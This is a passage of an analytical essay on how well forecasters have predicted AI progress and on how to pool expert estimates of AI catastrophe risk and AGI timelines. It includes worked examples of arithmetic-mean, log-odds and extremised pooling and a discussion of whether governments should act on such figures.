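Other groups expected the breakthrough sooner. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. That implies about a 7% chance by September 2026, again assuming a constant yearly chance, so the two surveys disagreed less about the near future than their dates suggest. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 and roughly a one-in-four chance of success before 2030. That question has stricter criteria, because the AI must work independently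 and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result.

Todd, who had forecast more progress than most on other tests, gave it only a 7% chance by December 2027. One reason was a belief that solving hard problems with known answers would be much easier than having new ideas. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but when many people make bold predictions, one of them is likely to be right, so his success is weak evidence about his other views.

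### Earlier surveys and the 2022 tournament

In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged their timing, taken together, "just right". But Sarma and colleagues describe a test, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. They report that the actual scores fell far out in the upper tail of the forecasts.

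The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
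| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four results, but neither group expected what happened. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Rapid improvement in language models could have caused all four surprises, though, and if they count as one test, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1, the geometric mean of the four ratios.

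The experts' advantage on AI disappeared when the institute counted all the resolved questions, on which experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

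Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). A later note raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90% from a subsequent update.

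At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario scheduled for two years after publication would take about 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32. An error of 8 to 13 months is small compared with a miss of 28 years, though most of the scenario's dramatic events were still to come.

The 65% figure also depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging within categories first gave results between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the method that made their scenario look worse, which is some reassurance about forecasters who grade themselves.

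Some of the scenario's individual predictions were too high and others too low. It had AI improving from 72% to 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, grew at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of the project's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

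Some public forecasts by company leaders have been wrong. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) marks as failures Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months and Elon Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025. Musk had predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. If one of these yearly forecasts eventually comes true, a fair score will also have to count the earlier ones that failed.

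Todd's kinder judgement is that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Amodei made the forecast about code in March 2025, so allowing eighteen months would extend the deadline to September 2026. The following month, Google said AI had written more than 75% of its production code, so even the extended forecast had probably failed, at least at Google.

Tripling the time allowed also makes a forecast much less useful. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the top companies expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If they said so in 2025, tripling the time allowed would widen the range to 2026–2037. Intelligibberish and Todd scored different forecasts, which is probably the main reason one finds no clear successes among these leaders and the other finds them nearly right.

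### How much evidence the scores contain

The number of forecasts that AI has exceeded overstates how many separate mistakes forecasters made. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and that many of Todd's forecasts assumed progress halfway between the old and new trends. Anyone who assumed this would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and task length all at once.

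Another common mistake was to think in percentage points instead of ratios. On some tests, AI's early scores grow by roughly the same factor each year. A score that doubles annually from 2% reaches 32% after four years, but a forecaster who adds two points a year would predict 10%. This mistake, too, would make many forecasts wrong for the same reason.

Like the forecast errors, the measurements of AI progress are not independent of one another. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited a selection of public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's programme for measuring task lengths. Costa calculates that the 71 results are equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. The audit covers a sample, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but results from one collection of tasks would share any flaw in those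 tasks.

Changes to a test can also make an accurate forecast look wrong. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its test. If one system could handle tasks twice as long as another could on the old version, the ratio on the new version would be about 2.3 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). Someone who had correctly forecast results on the old version would seem to have underestimated progress if scored on the new one.

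High benchmark scores may also overstate what AI can do. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. AI scored above the human expert level on RE-Bench at the end of 2025, as the forecasters had expected, but this didn't show that AI could do those experts' jobs.

Nobody can score a forecast without a date, so these comparisons exclude sceptics who never give one. Jessica Taylor is an exception. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks as false a 2023 prediction that AI would probably still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle in 2025.

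### From capability to catastrophe

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle a long disagreement about when to trust experts' intuitions. Kahneman had studied experts' errors, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment has regular patterns and they get enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn them. They also warned that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and may not notice the difference.

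Forecasts of benchmark scores come close to meeting these conditions. Scores follow fairly steady trends, and forecasters learn the results within about a year. They seem to learn from them, too. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts had, also raised their expectations more. Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts.

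Extinction meets neither condition, since it has never happened and nobody could learn from it afterwards. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, partly because feedback is slow and there are no good short-term proxies. Irving likewise expects the most important answers to come too late.

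A forecast of catastrophe also includes several claims that a capability forecast does not. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy a system with those capabilities, that it will defeat safeguards and that it will kill everyone by then. Each step needs its own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can also mislead, because a system able to defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the rest.

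The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on resolved questions and how high they estimated long-term risks to be. This was a weak test, because only four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks, and the most and least accurate groups differed so little in accuracy that any link would have been hard to see.

Someone who was wrong about the timing of powerful AI still has good reason to reconsider the risk, because an earlier arrival would leave researchers and governments less time to prepare. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. If a reader accepts those figures and, for simplicity, ignores the cases in between, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% raises the chance of catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%. This substantial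 increase comes from the reader's changed view of the timing and requires no extra trust in the people who forecast the benchmarks correctly.

Forecasters have also underestimated some dangerous capabilities, which bear more directly on catastrophe than mathematics does. Epoch AI's group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and the company did so. Many had doubted that AI could give much useful help to people without expert training. However, the group had correctly expected higher ratings for cybersecurity and for AI acting autonomously, so only one of the three increases was a surprise.

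How much a sceptic should raise their estimate of extinction risk after an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis depends on why they were sceptical. Someone who thought extinction unlikely because AI could never have an original idea should raise it, because the proof refutes that reason. The proof is almost no evidence against a different reason for scepticism, that killing people in every remote part of the world would be extremely hard.

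## Setting a probability from expert opinion, worked with numbers

Once a reader has weighed the experts' motives, independence and past accuracy, they still have to turn all of it into a number. Any method involves guesses, but it helps to make them one at a time, so that other people can see which guess produced the answer. A workable order is:

1. Fix the event and the date. "AI catastrophe" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of control or a very expensive cyberattack.
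2. Write down a rough estimate before looking at anyone else's. It doesn't have to be good, but it will show later how far the experts moved it.
3. Group the experts by their main source of evidence and give each group one figure, because a group whose members share their mistakes holds few independent opinions.
4. Adjust for selection and for past errors, either by changing a group's figure or by giving it less weight.
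5. Pool the figures, which means combining them into one by a stated rule.
6. Change the assumptions one at a time and see how far the answer moves.

Pooling looks like a technicality, but the choice of rule can change the answer more than many of the judgements that come before it.

### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The median is the middle one. The mean of log-odds converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back. This is the same as multiplying the *n* odds together and taking the *n*th root:

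pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

The rules treat small probabilities very differently. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 3.2%. If the lower estimate drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, but the log-odds average falls to 1.0%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean, which is exactly right if one expert has taken all the evidence into account and nobody can tell which expert that is. The mean of log-odds can also give probabilities that don't add up. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean of log-odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling the figures to total 100% would fix this, but then the probability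 of one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

A single careless expert can also drag the mean of log-odds down almost without limit. If one engineer gives a 50% chance that a dam will fail tonight and another gives one in a billion, the mean of their log-odds corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 32,000. It would be foolish to rely on that figure when deciding whether to sleep below the dam.

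But the arithmetic mean can also give absurd results. A commenter on the same post imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter reports that the median and the mean of log-odds have consistently beaten the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but nobody can run that comparison on forecasts of extinction.

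Which rule is better for AI risk depends on why the groups disagree. If a low figure reflects strong evidence that the other groups lack, the mean of log-odds is better because it gives that figure more weight. If the groups have much the same evidence and one of them has a better model of the world, the arithmetic mean is closer to the truth. The long debates between sceptics and alarmed experts look more like the second case, but not so clearly that a reader can ignore the mean of log-odds.

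Averaging log-odds also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, because a single zero makes the pooled odds zero. Adamczewski had this problem with the AI Impacts survey and tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones. The mean of log-odds roughly matched the arithmetic mean only after all answers below about 10% were raised to 10% and all those above about 90% were lowered to 90%. The arithmetic mean therefore discards much of the information in extreme answers.

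### One figure for the risk

Suppose a reader wants the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Three groups have given figures that come close:

| Group | Median | How the question differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | No deadline |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction or fewer than 5,000 survivors, so most kinds of disempowerment didn't count |
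| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | Didn't specify AI as the cause |

The researchers' figure is probably too high for a deadline of 2100, and the superforecasters' figure is too low for an event that includes disempowerment. The superforecasters also answered before ChatGPT was released. The calculation below therefore illustrates the method, and its result is not a reliable measure of what experts believe.

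The arithmetic mean of the three probabilities is about 10%, and the mean of their log-odds gives 3.9%. For the second figure, the three odds are 1 to 19, about 1 to 262, and 1 to 3. The product of 19, 262 and 3 is about 14,900, and its cube root is 24.6, so the combined odds are 1 to 24.6.

The safety leaders are the most selected group, so a reader might give them half as much weight as each of the others, or leave them out. Another reader might leave out the superforecasters, who badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

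| Weights for researchers, superforecasters and safety leaders | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 15% | 11.7% |

Halving the safety leaders' relative weight divides the answer by about 1.4 or 1.5, while switching from the arithmetic mean to log-odds divides it by about 2.6 or 2.8. The pooling rule therefore matters more than this discount, and excluding a group altogether can matter more than either. The median doesn't help, because with three groups it is the researchers' 5%, and it would still be 5% if the safety leaders had said 90%.

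The mismatch between the questions also matters, mainly if we average log-odds. If the superforecasters would have given the broader event 1%, the arithmetic mean rises only from 10.1% to 10.3%, but the probability from averaging log-odds rises from 3.9% to 5.3%.

Readers can average in their own rough estimate as another opinion. A reader who started at 1%, and gives a fifth of the weight to that estimate and four-fifths to the experts' pooled 3.9%, ends at about 3%. Under Bayes' rule, that amounts to treating the experts' combined opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. If that ratio seems too low, because the experts would be unlikely to worry this much if the danger were small, the reader should give their own estimate less weight.

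### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled estimate away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. It can be sensible because an average counts the forecasters' shared starting point more than once. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Their average is 25%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate 10%.

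*Average probabilities, not log odds* also considers a version of this example in which both experts start at 10% and move up to 25%. Someone with all the evidence would then be at 50%. Both experts forecast 25% in each version, but the right answer is below 25% in the first and above it in the second. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) therefore measures extremising from the base rate instead of from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%.

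This is a serious problem for AI risk because nobody knows the base rate, which determines whether the correction should raise or lower the estimate. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 lowers the pooled estimate from 3.9% to 0.8%. But if the experts all started from a base rate of 1%, the same correction should move the estimate away from 1%, which raises it to 7.5%.

Shared evidence further weakens the case for extremising. In an example based on the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, a bank wants to know the chance that its next borrower will default, and at first considers every default rate equally likely. One analyst has seen two borrowers default and says 75%. Another has seen one borrower default and one repay, and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. If the analysts saw four different people, three out of four defaulted, and the best estimate is 67%. But if they both saw the same defaulter,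 only two out of three people defaulted, and the best estimate is 60%, so extremising the average would make it less accurate.

When the experts are equally good, the weights in that model add up to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). This is the same formula as for the effective number of opinions, except that ρ here is the correlation between the experts' information. The total works roughly like the power in extremising. For three groups, it is 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5, but only 1.07 if the correlation is 0.9. With a power of 1.07, the pooled 3.9% becomes 3.1% or 4.3%, depending on the direction, so extremising makes little difference.

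Studies of real forecasts are consistent with this. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm, though it is not guaranteed to help. But *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because its members know a lot and share what they know. The researchers, superforecasters and safety leaders haven't worked as one team, but they have read many of the same arguments about AI, so it is safer to leave their pooled figure unchanged.

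### One date for AGI

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel and the safety leaders both forecast when AGI would arrive. The median LEAP expert said 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, and the median safety leader gave a 50% chance by 2033. The gap is more striking because LEAP asked only about non-physical work, while the safety leaders' definition required machines that could do more than 90% of all jobs, including manual ones.

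AI experts have tended to expect slow progress, and a reader may want to correct for that. The size of the correction is a guess, but the AI Impacts surveys provide a basis for one. In 2022, the combined forecast was that machines able to do every task were 38 years away. That forecast would have left 37 years in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that the new combined forecast was 24. Judged by the later survey, the earlier forecast was too long by a factor of about 1.5.

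LEAP's date of 2050 is 24 years from 2026, and dividing that by 1.5 gives 16 years, or 2042. The safety leaders have no scored record as a group. The closest substitute may be the *AI 2027* scenario, and progress in 2025 ran at roughly 70% of the pace it predicted. At that pace, a predicted wait of seven years becomes ten. The last column gives the LEAP experts twice the weight of the safety leaders, which is the same discount for selection as before.

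| Assumption about past errors | LEAP experts | Safety leaders | Weighted date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts have learned from them | 2050 | 2033 | 2044 |
| Experts still expect progress to be too slow | 2042 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Same, and safety leaders expect it to be too fast | 2042 | 2036 | 2040 |

These dates depend on LEAP's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Without it, the LEAP experts don't reach 50% until the late 2050s, and the weighted date becomes about 2049 if they have learned from their errors and 2042 if they haven't.

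There is evidence for both possibilities. LEAP's experts did raise their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that about three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast on the ten-point scale. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

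The experts' forecasts of METR's task lengths also suggest that they still underestimate AI progress. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030, while the median superforecaster's was 2028. Experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the two expert medians may come from different people. Still, the forecasts give some reason to doubt that experts have fully corrected their bias. A date around 2040, with at least a decade of uncertainty on either side, is easier to defend than one in the late 2040s.

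### Mistakes that change the answer

It is a mistake to weight each group by its number of respondents, because that number mostly reflects how many invitations the organiser sent. The mistake is easy to make, since surveys always report the number. The researchers' 5% came from 1,321 people and the safety leaders' 25% from 59. If the two groups are weighted by size, the researchers get 96% of the weight and the combined mean is 5.9%.

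Some people discount only the side they dislike. Pooling by log-odds gives 1.4% if a reader excludes the safety leaders because of selection, and 11.7% if a reader excludes the superforecasters because of their record on AI. Both objections are fair, but the estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

A reader can also easily discount a group twice for the same fault. Suppose they halve the safety leaders' 25% because worried people choose that career, and then give the group a weight of only 0.2 for the same reason. The arithmetic mean is then 4.7%, whereas the low weight alone would give 7.2%. The same mistake is harder to notice with timelines. LEAP's experts answered months before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. A reader can move the experts' date earlier because of that report, or because the experts usually expect progress to be too slow. But if the report is also the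 reader's main evidence for the second reason, it should move the date only once.

The last mistake is to treat a discounted consensus as evidence for the opposite view. Someone who decides that safety leaders would be alarmed regardless of the facts should give their opinion no weight. That leaves a probability of 2.7% or 1.4%, and the leaders' alarm is no reason to go lower.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

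Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would object to a government relying on a probability set this way. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can't estimate the risk from superintelligent AI as car insurers estimate accidents, by counting similar past events, because there haven't been any. Proposed comparisons include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which reveal little about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better as a guide. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extending the trend in those deaths would probably give a very low risk, but that estimate would apply only to today's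 technology.

Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids when they infer the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones. There is no such theory for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

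Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't settle whose estimate of extinction risk is right. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and a cautious one who never goes below 1%. If the true risk of extinction is one in a million, the cautious forecaster exaggerates it ten-thousandfold, yet it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough, which is still far more than any forecaster has answered.

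Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons to suspect the opposite too, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject.

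Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, which publishes forecasts, so the view is not neutral. The general reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. A government that refuses to pay for a precaution is acting as if the risk were below some level, and writing that level down lets others challenge it. Governments may face such choices soon. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

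People can also compare a risk with a threshold without being precise about either. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey on AI and national security. For 61% of respondents, the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

For a simple decision, the threshold is easy to calculate. If a measure's cost is a certain fraction of the harm that a catastrophe would do, the measure is worth it when:

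probability of catastrophe > cost ÷ share of the risk that the measure removes

Take 2% and 10%, the median LEAP expert's estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 after slow and rapid progress. The costs and benefits here are invented:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | At 2% | At 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent safety tests | 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% | Do it | Do it |
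| A long pause in AI development | 1% | 25% | 4% | Don't | Do it |

People who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 10% can therefore agree on the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But applying their advice to the pause still requires a probability, because on these figures rejecting the pause makes sense only if the risk is below 4%. They also write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and a commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that when forecasts are so unreliable.

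Their warning still applies to the pause, because the 4% threshold lies between the two pooled estimates. With equal weights, the three groups' figures come to 3.9% by log-odds and 10.1% by arithmetic mean, so whether a government halted an industry would depend on the pooling rule. Few citizens would accept that as a justification. The size of the harm is just as hard to agree on. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could make the loss a thousand times larger, which would lower the threshold to 0.004%, and then almost any guess would justify the pause.

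The share of the risk that a pause would remove is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. If a pause removed 50% of the risk instead of 25%, the threshold would fall to 2%. Sarma and colleagues note that policymakers have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show whether an action would change it. They would rather have forecasters estimate what happens under different policies. They also want governments to prepare for short timelines without waiting for agreement on the odds, as defence planners do for wars they think unlikely. Governments should also name in advance the events that would make them reconsider, they argue, such as an AI system that can by itself complete a software project that takes several weeks.
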